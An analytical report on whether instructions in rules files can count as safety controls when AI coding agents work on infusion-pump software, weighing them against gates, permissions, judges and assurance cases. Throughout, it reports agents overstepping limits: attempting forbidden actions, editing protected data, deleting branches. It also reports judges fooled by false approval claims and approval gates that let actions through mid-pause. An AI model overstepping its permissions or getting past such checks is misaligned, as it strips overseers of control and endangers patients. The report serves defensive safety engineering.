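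Adding rules makes conflicts more likely. In a 278-word file, Dhuri told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add protection against duplicate requests, which the tasks did not call for. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed the rule about duplicates, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri had not intended this contradiction, and a pump team writing a longer file will probably miss one too.

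*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 621 versions of rules files from real projects and 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made under them. A file contained about 24 instructions on average. The researchers generated small programs to check individual instructions against the changed files, and found that agents complied more often than not. But the instructions split sharply into those that agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed.

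The split may be smaller than it looks, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant set of changes and so could score only 0% or 100%. The checks also covered fewer than half of the security instructions that had looked checkable. If the split is real, an average over many rules doesn't help the pump manufacturer, because its one important rule could belong to either group.

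### Rules files against tools and gates

Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, argues that long rules files overload an agent, and that tools should enforce a project's coding conventions instead. In a narrower accompanying experiment from July 2026, Winninger planted 11 backdoors (hidden malicious flaws) in two versions of a 500-line program and had a small model, Gemma 4 e4b, look for them. One version had loose conventions and kept its overall rules in a central document. In the other, tools enforced strict conventions, and the rules were next to the code they applied to.

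The reviewer found 6 backdoors in the loose version and 9 in the strict one. With a tool for looking up documentation, it found 9 and 10, respectively. The experiment measures how easily a reviewer finds flaws and does not directly measure whether an agent obeys a rules file. Winninger calls the result preliminary, and an earlier version of the reviewer's prompt produced the opposite result. McMillan's results are also evidence against the idea that longer files are less effective. For the pump, the experiment suggests at most that enforced conventions would help a reviewer notice a bad edit.

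Dhuri tested enforcement more directly, by placing a gate between three agents and a mock service with forbidden shortcuts. The agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate blocked every forbidden request. Because of a script error, Dhuri never tested the shortcuts involving the service with only the rules file in place, so the study can't show how many attempts would have succeeded under that condition.

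### Comparing the rates with SIL 1

SIL 1 requires a probability of failure on demand below 0.1, or 10%. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests had failure rates of 19.2% overall and 10.5% in the best configuration, so a slightly better model might seem to qualify.

But a rate per run counts every task, not just the demands. If the pump's agent edited the dose-limit table in 4% of tasks without the rule and 2% with it, the rule would have failed on half the demands, even though 2% looks low.

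Zhang and colleagues' rate is even further from measuring how often models break explicit instructions, because their tasks contained no explicit rule to break. It is closer to a *demand rate*, which is how often some protection would have been needed. The tasks were also chosen to tempt the agent, so everyday work would probably produce fewer demands.

Some of the other studies allow a rough estimate. In Qu and colleagues' pairs, each scenario where the agent went out of scope without the statement can count as a demand. In the "@tracked" tests, every function counts as a demand because no agent added the comment unprompted.

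| Test | Failures | Estimated probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 | 3 against 12 demands | 0.25 |
| Qu and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 against 16 demands | 0.19 |
| Qu and colleagues, GLM-4.6 | 0 against 13 demands | Below 0.21, with 95% confidence |
| Tsuchida and colleagues, Opus 5, direct order | 22.0% of sessions | 0.22 |
| McMillan, Sonnet 4.6, 250-line file | 32.3% of functions | 0.32 |

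None of these results supports a figure below 0.1, so they don't justify the factor of 10 that the limited-credit view would allow. A SIL would also require evidence about systematic failures. GLM-4.6 had no failures, but 13 demands are too few to prove much. A newer model with a simple prohibition might do much better, and the pump manufacturer can show that its own agent does, but it can't take the figure from the published studies.

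### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would use a realistic safety-critical project with one protected file, such as the dose-limit table, and keep the model, prompt and tools fixed. The researchers would publish their predictions and planned analysis in advance, as Dhuri did. They would run each task several times with no rules file, with a rule against editing the protected file, and with a neutral file of the same length, to separate the effect of the rule from that of having a file at all. The agent would be able to change a disposable copy of the protected file, and a program outside its control would record every edit.

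The researchers would identify the demands from the runs without the rule. If about 16% of tasks produced a demand, as in Qu and colleagues' hand-picked set for Sonnet 4.6, they would need roughly 180 different tasks to collect the 29 clean demands that support a factor of 10. Ordinary maintenance tasks would produce demands less often, so the researchers would need many more of them.

They would then repeat the study in long sessions, after the harness had condensed the agent's context, with requests that conflict with the rule, and with the rule reworded. Finally, they would replace the model with its successor and predict the new failure rate before measuring it.

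If the rate stayed below 0.1 throughout, supporters of limited credit would have the evidence they now lack, and supporters of measured credit could reasonably ask for more than a factor of 10. If the average was low but the same few tasks failed on every run, opponents of any credit would be right to treat those failures as systematic, because a hospital's pump software might need those tasks. If the successor model's rate could not be predicted, any credit would last only until the model was next changed.

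## Which rules enforcement can and cannot cover

The view that instructions deserve no credit as safety controls is easiest to defend when a file permission or a gate can enforce the same rule. If nothing can enforce the rule, giving the instruction no credit may leave it without a control. How much this matters depends on how many safety rules cannot be enforced and whether something else can address the hazards they are meant to prevent.

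Four rules for the pump's coding agent illustrate the limits:

- The hash of the dose-limit table must not change.
- The agent may change no more than five files without approval.
- Every change eventually gets a review.
- The agent must not weaken a safety requirement when rewording it.

### What a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce if it must decide before each action and cannot undo it afterwards. The gate must never let a violation through, and it must never block or alter an action in a sequence that complies. Without the second condition, a gate could prevent every violation by blocking everything.

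Ray proves that a gate can meet both conditions only if each violation happens at a definite step and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it. The gate must also recognise that step from the actions so far and the proposed one. Computer scientists call a rule whose violations happen at a definite step a *safety property*, whether or not breaking it would hurt anyone.

A gate cannot enforce a rule that has no definite moment of violation. Some endless sequence of actions breaks such a rule, even though the agent could still comply after any finite number of those actions. The gate can check only the actions so far, so it has to allow each one because the agent might still comply later, and it ends up allowing the whole violation.

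The hash rule is easy to enforce because a violation happens the moment a write changes the table, and the gate can detect it by comparing hashes. A file permission enforces the same rule without a comparison.

To enforce the five-file limit, the gate must keep a list of the files the agent has changed since the last approval. It allows further edits to those files but blocks edits to a sixth until someone approves. The gate enforces only the wording of the rule, so an agent that fit a very large change into five files would still comply.

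Counters can make a set of rules hard to check in advance. Ray shows that if rules may use two counters that go both up and down, no program can always tell whether the rules forbid anything. Under some further restrictions, counters that only go up avoid this problem, and they are enough for a daily spending cap on each recipient. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to keep its gate's rules simple.

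The rule "every change eventually gets a review" is never definitively broken at any particular moment. If the agent edits a file on Monday and nobody has reviewed it by Friday, someone may still do so on Saturday. A gate that blocked the edit might stop a change that would have been reviewed, and a gate that allowed it could do nothing if the review never came. Ray's example of such a rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment.

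The manufacturer can make the rule enforceable by changing it to "no release before review". A violation would then happen at release, when the gate can check that a reviewer has approved every change since the previous release. Unreleased changes could go unreviewed indefinitely, but they would not reach a patient. A five-day deadline for review would work less well, because the violation would happen when the fifth day ended, and the gate would have no action to block.

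An agent breaks the rule against weakening a requirement at a definite moment, when it saves the weaker text, but no program can reliably recognise the violation. Ray's theorem allows a gate to consult an outside source about such questions only if the source is always right, and in practice the gate would have to rely on a judge that makes mistakes.

### How many rules ordinary code can enforce

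In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) classified 126 requirements for three agents: an airline customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a customer owns a ticket before cancelling it. The enforceable share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57, though a language model had written those requirements.

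The 74% figure probably overstates how much enforcement can cover. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks and found only seven with rules precise enough to verify. They took two of their three sets of requirements from those seven, so vaguer rules were unlikely to be included.

The requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Some become enforceable if a developer accepts a cruder rule. For example, an airline might tell its agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could instead block the compensation tool until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation", but then a customer who asked for "some money back" would get nothing.

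When the rules were only in the prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model, tools and tasks. Newer models would probably do better. Enforcement eliminated these violations by design. The agents also completed slightly more tasks with enforcement, although some of the gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped the agents find a permitted way to finish.

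### Misses and false blocks

Suppose one of the pump's requirements is "the pump shall stop and sound an alarm if the programmed rate exceeds the limit". While tidying the text, the agent changes this to "the pump should sound an alarm if the rate significantly exceeds the limit". The alarm is now only recommended, the pump no longer has to stop, and small excesses are allowed.

According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a rewording can change a rule's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision or implied threshold of risk. This is a useful checklist, although the paper deals with AI safety policies and not engineering requirements. Three people checked policies that a model had reworded with the aim of keeping the meaning. About 3% failed at first because the three did not all agree that the meaning had survived. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements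 Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), people assessed a model's revisions of their own requirements. Most had no complaint, but a minority reported lost meaning or other problems.

A gate for this rule needs a judge, usually a language model, that scores how likely each rewording is to weaken the requirement. The gate blocks any rewording that scores above a threshold. A *miss* is a weakening that the gate lets through, and a *false block* is a harmless rewording that it stops. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false blocks.

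Claude Code's auto mode uses a judge of this kind to approve or block the coding agent's actions. Anthropic describes the mode as a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails. It cites past incidents, such as an agent deleting remote branches because it misinterpreted an instruction.

According to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's test results, the first stage of the judge wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. The full system cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 examples. The table applies these rates to 1,000 rewordings of pump requirements, assuming 30 weaken a requirement.

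| Judge | Weakenings missed, out of 30 | Harmless rewordings blocked, out of 970 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 2 | 82 |
| Full system | 5 | 4 |

For the pump, the first stage alone would be better, because an engineer can review 82 harmless rewordings in a few hours. A developer who runs hundreds of commands a day might reasonably prefer the full system. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports far more misses on deliberately ambiguous cases, so the real rates for pump requirements could be very different.

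Ray proves that for each miss rate there is a lowest possible false-block rate that no combination of judges using the same information can beat. Improving on that limit takes more information. The pump team could, for example, give the judge the hazard analysis that explains why each requirement exists.

Ray also tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from a security benchmark, 35 of which were malicious. Depending on the judge, a malicious instruction scored higher than a legitimate one 66% to 86% of the time. When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5% of malicious instructions, every judge had to block all the instructions. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones. The calibration had to be cautious because there were so few malicious examples, and the judges saw the instructions without context. A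 strong current model that could read the whole requirement would probably do much better.

Even a good judge will eventually miss a weakening. If it has a 5% chance of missing each one, independently, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

False claims can also mislead judges. When Ray added a short statement that an administrator had already approved the request, misses rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested this way. This is another reason to withhold the agent's explanation from any model that checks its work.

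Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a small model to judge actions. The gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only with the gate. A manufacturer therefore has to test the agent with the gate running, because scoring old logs can't predict the gate's effect.

### Checking a rewording with logic

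Part of the judgement can be calculated. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses a language model to translate requirements into logical formulas. It then compares the old requirement with the new one using a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

A new requirement is weaker if it permits a situation that the old one ruled out. Suppose the old text says that an alarm must sound if the rate exceeds 10, and the new text says 12. The solver searches for a case that satisfies the new rule and breaks the old one:

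(rate > 12 ⇒ alarm) and not (rate > 10 ⇒ alarm)

The new text allows a rate of 11 with no alarm, which the old text forbids, so the new text is weaker. If there were no such case, the new text would be at least as strict as the old one. The solver's answer about the formulas is exact, but the model may have mistranslated the sentences into formulas.

Hall and Eiers tested the method on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. They put one defect into each, such as a changed threshold, and the method caught 63. It missed one because the available variables could not express the difference. None of the defects made the set of requirements contradictory, so checking only for contradictions would have missed all 64.

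They also tried this with the 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. A model translated the requirements into formulas, turned the formulas back into sentences, and translated those sentences into formulas again. Nine of the new formulas differed from the originals, and one round of corrections fixed them all. Some of the nine had lost part of the original meaning, such as a condition, so the count gives only a rough idea of how often harmless rewordings would cause false alarms.

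Sometimes the original requirement is itself ambiguous. The model translated each of the 64 dialysis requirements five times, and for 12 of them it produced conflicting formulas. One pair of requirements set different thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, which left it unclear which threshold applied at exactly 200. An engineer would have to decide that before judging whether a rewording was weaker.

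Hall and Eiers did not measure whether the formulas matched what the original writers meant. Their formulas describe one moment at a time, so they can't fully express "the pump stops and remains stopped". Hall and Eiers also warn against using the results in safety-critical work without expert review. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports errors of meaning in a similar tool's first translations of 13 out of 112 industrial requirements. The method would be a good filter for the pump team, but its judgments could still be wrong.

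### How approval gates fail in practice

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate controls every action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether approval, cancellation and timeout controls stop an agent in six widely used frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

Five of the six frameworks let a person approve an action in advance, while CrewAI takes feedback only afterwards. In all five, a request for approval paused only one branch of the agent's work, so an action on a parallel branch could go ahead before the person answered. Some frameworks also repeated an action after a pause, or completed one after reporting that it had been cancelled or timed out. Khan says that the controls do less than they appear to, but does not call these behaviours bugs.

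The pump's agent might ask a pharmacist to approve a new dose-limit table and start a release in the same step. The pharmacist could refuse, but by then the release might already have gone out.

Khan ran four language models in LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they were likely to make an action go ahead during a pause. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It never happened when Khan sent every action through SoundGate, a separate program outside the framework. SoundGate holds each action until someone decides on it, and blocks rejected actions, repeated actions and any action from a cancelled run. On more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time, so the everyday risk is much lower than 215 in 1,200.

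Like any reference monitor, SoundGate cannot stop an action that bypasses it. Khan shows that the operating system can force network traffic through the gate, but files and other local channels need separate restrictions. Before counting an approval gate as a safety control, the pump manufacturer should test it with simultaneous actions, a cancellation and a restart.

### Making a review impossible to skip

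*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a language for rules such as "no release before review". A team lists the stages of its work, the tools available at each stage and the checkers that must approve a task. The system issues a single-use digital token when the checkers approve, and no task can run without one.

Prifti and colleagues prove that an agent in such a system cannot skip a check or override a checker's veto. The proof assumes that agents cannot forge tokens, that they can use only the tools assigned to their current stage, and that every operation goes through the system. If the pump's agent had a password that let it publish a release directly, the guarantee would fail. The theorem also does not establish that the checkers are right.

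The main benefit is that many hidden defects become visible stops. Prifti and colleagues illustrate this with five stages of work, each with a 10% chance of introducing a defect. Three checkers each miss 20% of defects, and in 30% of checks they share the same blind spot. The chance that all three miss a defect is then

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.066

Over five stages, the chance of releasing a hidden defect is at most about 3.3%. If one in ten attempts to repair a detected defect fails, work also has up to a 4.7% chance of stopping to wait for a person. Without enforced checks, the chance of releasing a defect would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. All these inputs are assumptions, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit of enforcement because it assumes that an agent working from instructions never catches its own mistakes.

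Prifti and colleagues also tested an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with hidden tests. They wanted the agent to fix each bug with the smallest possible change. Putting this advice in the prompt made no significant difference. When a checker inspected each fix and sent back those that changed too much, the share of bugs the agent fixed was about 14 to 20 percentage points higher than with the advice alone, across four runs.

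This result is stronger evidence for checking than for enforcement. In one comparison, a simple loop without tokens or guarantees fixed 59.7% of the bugs, and the full system fixed 60.7%. The experiment also used an advisory mode in which violations never stopped the work, so it did not test the theorem's main benefit. With a much weaker model, the written advice did raise the success rate, from 9.1% to 19.2%, while the full system reached only 14.1%.

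### Sorting the pump's rules

A manufacturer also needs a way to decide which rules to enforce. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes that the team first write down who is acting, what they want to do, what the action would affect and under what conditions. The team would also record what the control should decide, what evidence it will leave and who is responsible for it.

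A rule is suitable for checking at run time if breaking it would cause harm that is hard to undo and a program has all the information it needs before the action. The rule should also be precise, require little judgement and leave clear evidence. Other rules belong in the system's design or in later audits, and ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a program can check that a supplier is on the approved list, but it can't decide whether a ranking of suppliers is fair, so Koch assigns fairness to design, audits and human review.

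Most rules need more than one kind of control. For the pump, the result might look like this:

| Rule | Design | Run-time check | Person's decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The table's hash must not change | A separate account owns the table | The release program compares hashes | Pharmacists sign new versions | Refused writes and hash comparisons |
| No more than five files without approval | Every write goes through the gate | The gate blocks a sixth file | An engineer approves further changes | A log of files and approvals |
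| No release before review | The agent has no release password | The release program looks for missing approvals | A reviewer checks each change | Signed approvals |
| Do not weaken a requirement | The agent can only propose new wording | A judge or solver flags suspicious wording | An engineer accepts or rejects it | Audits of accepted wording |

Koch presents the method as a proposal and has not tested it on real projects. The criteria are rules of thumb, so two teams could sort the same rule differently.

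### What remains for an instruction alone

The rule against weakening requirements depends less on the instruction if the agent can only propose new wording and an engineer compares it with the original. The instruction then only reduces the number of bad proposals.

Rules that require an agent to notice something are harder to replace with enforcement. Suppose the agent should tell a pharmacist when an approved limit looks wrong for a child. It breaks this rule by doing nothing, so a gate has no action to block. The manufacturer could require a report on children's limits before each release, but a program can only confirm that the report exists, so noticing a wrong limit still depends on the model.

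Human review can cover the hazard behind this rule if pharmacists check the children's limits themselves, with a warning from the agent as a useful extra. These checks are manageable because the table changes only occasionally.

People are much less reliable when they have to approve many small actions in a row. Hyrax describes a study by Anthropic in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while a model judge stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The judge's block rate did not change with session length, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic was testing its own product, and software testers approving commands may behave differently from pharmacists checking doses.

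Hyrax also reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of plans, and infers that they read plans more carefully. Users may also reject more plans because plans contain more to object to. Still, the pump manufacturer would do better to show its engineer all the reworded requirements in one list before each release, with the old and new texts side by side, than to ask for approval after every edit.

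Review cannot help when a model inside the pump has to act within seconds. Suppose its instructions tell it to reduce a painkiller if the nurse's notes suggest the patient is becoming too drowsy. No program can recognise every way a nurse might describe this, and the dose check would allow the current rate because that rate is within the limit. A separate monitor that stops the pump when the patient's breathing slows could still control the hazard, even though nothing enforces the instruction. Without such a monitor, a manufacturer that did not count the instruction as a safety control would have to justify the remaining risk, leave the decision to a nurse or remove the feature.

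## What an assurance case can rest on an instruction

Test results and gates help a safety argument only if an assessor can see which claim each one supports. Supporters of no credit leave an instruction out of the safety argument. Supporters of limited credit list it beside the gate with a small fixed value, and supporters of measured credit use it to justify a number for the agent's behaviour.

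### How engineers build an assurance case

In its guidance on infusion pumps, FDA recommends starting an assurance case with a claim about the safety of the whole pump and dividing it into more specific claims until evidence can support each one directly. The arguments can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. FDA also recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is complete. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the review of assurance cases, a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

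The part of the assurance case about the dose-limit table can be short. The main claim is that every pump ships with the limits the pharmacists signed. The two supporting claims are that the release contains the signed table and that the dose check reads that table.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds *defeaters*, which are doubts that an assessor or developer can attach to any part of the case. The developer must refute each defeater with its own argument and evidence, or accept what remains as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect the lower claims, taken together, to guarantee the claim above them. A claim that the agent was told not to change the table does not guarantee that it left the table unchanged, so the manufacturer needs a further claim that the agent obeys.

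Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence would look the same if the claim were false. The rules file would, because it contains the same sentence whether or not the agent obeyed it. A record of test sessions is better evidence, but it supports only a claim about those sessions. To conclude anything about the agent's future work, the manufacturer needs a theory of why the tests predict it, and Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation lacks such theories.

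### The pump case in three versions

| | No credit | Limited credit | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot change the limits in a released pump | The agent rarely tries to change the table, and the gate stops nearly every attempt | This agent attempts a forbidden write in fewer than 0.5% of tasks, and the gate stops nearly every attempt |
| Argument | A separate account owns the table, and the release program rejects any table that differs from the signed one | The instruction cuts attempts by a factor of up to 10, and the gate handles the rest | The test tasks represent next year's tasks, so the measured rate will hold |
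| Evidence | Refused writes from the agent's account, and hash comparisons for each release | Drills with and without the instruction, records that it was loaded, and gate tests | 598 randomly chosen tasks without an attempt, records of the model version, and gate tests |
| First doubt | Could the agent reach the limits another way, such as by pointing the dose check at a copy? | Could the misreading that causes an attempt also defeat the instruction? | Will the result hold for new tasks or a new model? |
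| What would answer it | A test of the finished release, in which the pump refuses a rate above each signed limit | Drills that include misleading comments, and a first mistake that comes from someone other than the model | Fresh tasks drawn regularly, a fixed model version, and a claim that expires when anything changes |

The doubt about the no-credit version is the easiest to answer, because an engineer can test the finished release against every limit in the table. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the underlying difference with two arguments about a nuclear reactor. The first is that it can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and the second is that such an explosion is very unlikely. They consider the first much stronger. "The agent has no way to write to the table" is an argument of the first kind, if it is true.

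Drills only partly answer the independence objection to the limited-credit version. If the agent still obeys the instruction when a comment wrongly says that pharmacists approved 12, that rules out one shared cause of failure but leaves others that nobody has thought of. The measured-reliability version gives the manufacturer a more precise claim but requires it to keep renewing the evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby's account of critical-systems practice supports the no-credit version. They argue that black-box tests, such as random testing and attacks by hired testers, give very low confidence in a learned model. If engineers can provide only weak assurance for one component, they generally need another to compensate, such as a strongly assured *guard* that checks the first one's output as it runs. They also criticise developers who rely on adjusting the model itself, for instance by further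 training. Their paper draws on experience with aircraft and other critical systems, reports no experiments and does not discuss coding agents. But an instruction changes a model less deeply than training does, so the criticism applies to instructions at least as strongly.

The same experience also shows a weakness in the no-credit version. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that did not cover the hazards, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where nobody had dealt with the failure of a single sensor. The pump's gate could likewise protect a signed table with a wrong limit for children. File permissions cannot show that the pharmacists' limits are right, so the manufacturer needs a separate argument for that.

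### An invented calculation

The figures in this example are invented. The pump's agent carries out 1,000 tasks a year. It attempts a forbidden write in 5% of them without the instruction and in 0.5% with it. The gate fails once in 1,000 attempts.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Forbidden writes a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 50 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Instruction works in every task | 5 | 0.005 | 200 years |
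| Instruction missing from one task in 10 | 9.5 | 0.0095 | 105 years |
| Instruction has lost its effect | 50 | 0.05 | 20 years |

Suppose the manufacturer's case claims 0.005 forbidden writes a year, but the instruction then stops working because the supplier updates the model or a change to the harness drops the rules file from the input. The rate returns to 0.05, ten times the claimed rate, although the gate works exactly as before. Even if the instruction is missing from only one task in 10, the rate is nearly double the claimed one.

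Now suppose the manufacturer can tolerate 0.01 forbidden writes a year. With the instruction credited, the gate looks good enough. Without that credit, it is five times too weak. To be safe in both situations, the manufacturer has to satisfy

*N* × *a* × *g* ≤ *T*

where *N* is the number of tasks a year, *a* is the share with an attempt when the instruction has no effect, *g* is the chance that the gate fails and *T* is the tolerable number of forbidden writes. Here 1,000 × 0.05 × *g* must be at most 0.01, so the gate may fail no more than once in 5,000 attempts. With that gate, the expected number is 0.01 a year if the instruction fails completely and 0.001 if it works.

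Under a cautious rule, the safety claim must hold even if the instruction fails completely, but the assurance case may record that the instruction lowers the demand on the gate.

The rule still depends on the 5% attempt rate, which was measured on one model. A more persistent successor might attempt the write in 20% of tasks without the instruction, and the improved gate would then let through 0.04 such writes a year. A stricter manufacturer could assume an attempt in every task, which would require a gate that fails at most once in 100,000 attempts. An agent that retries within a task would need an even more reliable gate. A program that compares two hashes might meet the 1-in-100,000 limit, but a model that judges wording would not.

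Recording the lower demand helps engineers detect when the instruction stops working. The manufacturer should expect about five refused writes a year while the instruction works and about four a month once it stops. If engineers investigate whenever they see three or more refused writes in a month, they have a 79% chance of noticing the failure in its first full month. If attempts are independent of one another, fewer than 1% of months when the instruction is working would cause a false alarm.

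### When the gate and the instruction fail together

The calculation multiplies the number of attempts by the gate's failure rate, which is valid only if the gate fails at that rate on the attempts the instruction doesn't prevent. The FDA tells pump manufacturers to consider common-cause failures, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't simply assume failures are independent, even when separate teams built the components.

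Suppose the rules file and the gate both load from one settings file, and loading fails in one session out of 1,000. The gate never fails otherwise. The agent then does one task a year with neither protection, and it has a 5% chance of attempting the forbidden write in that task. The expected number of forbidden writes is 0.05 a year, the same as with no instruction. The instruction still prevents about 45 attempts a year, but the gate would have blocked all of them. The problem would not show up in the log of refused writes, because a gate that has not loaded refuses nothing.

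The result could be worse if the agent and the gate misread the same text. Suppose misleading comments cause all five attempts that remain with the instruction in place, and the gate is a second model that reads the same comments and allows half of those attempts. The agent then makes 2.5 forbidden writes a year, 500 times the claimed number. Even the cautious figure of 0.05 is too low by a factor of 50, because the gate's failure rate of one in 1,000 came from tests without such comments.

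The manufacturer can remove the first cause by making the agent's program refuse to start unless the gate is running. It can remove the second by comparing hashes instead. If it has to use a model as the gate, it should test that model on the attempts that got past the instruction, and use the resulting failure rate in the assurance case.

### Where the instruction fits in a larger case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, proposes a structure that would separate the instruction from the gate. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The structure starts with an ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. This is supported by a system argument, which covers the hazards, the architecture and human oversight. Arguments about the individual AI models sit below the system argument.

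The gate belongs in the system argument. In Habli and colleagues' example, an AI keeps a drone stable in flight, and a monitor prevents sudden large commands from reaching the propellers. The monitor reduces the AI's contribution to the risk of collision and may reduce what the developer has to prove about the AI. Habli and colleagues do not say where a prompt belongs, but they suggest that the argument about a purpose-specific model could cover documents retrieved to adapt a general-purpose model to a task. An instruction seems to fit there too.

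Another of their examples shows how much a model argument may leave for the system argument to cover. A model recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. It proposed a large, sudden change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. When the researchers penalised such changes in training, the share fell to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. A developer who had to prevent every sudden change would also need a limit outside the model.

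A well-structured safety case is still weak if its evidence is weak. For example, a pump team could draw a perfect diagram without ever trying to write to the table. Habli and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They also cite the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise.

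### Evidence for each change

The evidence must also apply to the version that reaches patients. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes that evidence may support a step such as merging code or releasing firmware only if it matches the exact version by hash, matches the policy in force and is still current. The source of the evidence must also be independent enough for the risk and able to establish the property in question.

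Koch writes the last condition as an intersection:

trusted properties = claimed properties ∩ properties the source can establish

Suppose a record from the pump project shows that the rules file was loaded, and someone offers it as proof both that the agent received the instruction and that the table is unchanged. The record can establish only the first. In Koch's strict version, the system rejects the whole record because it was offered as proof of something it cannot establish. A successful result also cannot override a failed one for the same claim, so a passing software test would not cancel a hash mismatch.

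Koch distinguishes five levels of independence. The first and lowest is an agent checking its own work, and the message "I did not change the table" is only a check of this kind. The second is a check in a fresh context, and the third is a check by a separate verifier with protected tests. The fourth requires someone with verified authority who cannot alter the work or the criteria, and the fifth requires a qualified person or team that is organisationally independent. A second model does not reach the top two levels just because it has a different prompt or maker. The pharmacists could reach them, provided they sign through accounts the agent cannot use.

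Each item of evidence also lists the changes that would invalidate it. If the supplier replaces the model, the pump team has to repeat its tests of the instruction, but the comparison between the released table and the signed one remains valid. Koch also wants a final check immediately before release. If a pharmacist approves a version on Monday and the agent edits it on Tuesday, Wednesday's release should stop because the version's hash no longer matches the approved one. If a manager goes ahead without retesting the instruction, the record should show the test as "waived", not "pass".

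Koch has shown that software can encode and test these rules, but not that the rules reduce defects in real projects. The scheme also assumes that the requirements are correct and the people with authority are honest. Its most useful feature for the pump is that it separates evidence that stops being valid when the model is replaced from evidence that remains valid.

### When meaning matters and no gate exists

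The cautious rule is harder to apply to the pump, where the model should reduce the painkiller dose when a nurse's notes suggest the patient is too drowsy. The manufacturer could add a crude check that stops the pump whenever the notes contain the word "drowsy", but it would also react to "less drowsy than yesterday". The FDA lists nurses working around software limits as a hazard, and gives limits that don't suit the treatment as one cause.

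The manufacturer can rely on nurses to catch the problem, claim credit for the tested model or withdraw the function. In another invented example, nurses at a hospital record signs of excessive drowsiness 100 times a year and forget to lower the dose in 10 of those cases. Once they come to rely on the model, they forget in 30. In tests, the model misses one such note in 20.

| Arrangement | Doses left too high in a year |
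|---|---|
| Function withdrawn, nurses act alone | 10 |
| Model works as tested, nurses as careful as before | 0.5 |
| Model works as tested, nurses rely on it | 1.5 |
| Model misses one note in six, nurses rely on it | 5 |
| Model has lost the instruction, nurses rely on it | 30 |

The less favourable rows are realistic. *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, warns that users may check a device's output less closely as they become familiar with it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes a safeguard that worked less well in practice, a system for removing invented content from clinical notes drafted by TORTUS AI's software. The system cut the affected share of text from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated consultations, about sevenfold, but from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones, only slightly more than twofold.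 These are the company's own figures, and the system is a separate safeguard, not an instruction. If the pump's model weakened by the same proportion, it would miss about one note in six.

An assurance case should therefore base the credit it gives human review on measurements of nurses who already use the model. In the example, that means using the figure of 30 forgotten doses, not 10. Nurses also have to check the patient and the notes themselves, because if they only approve the model's proposals, they won't catch a case where the model proposes nothing.

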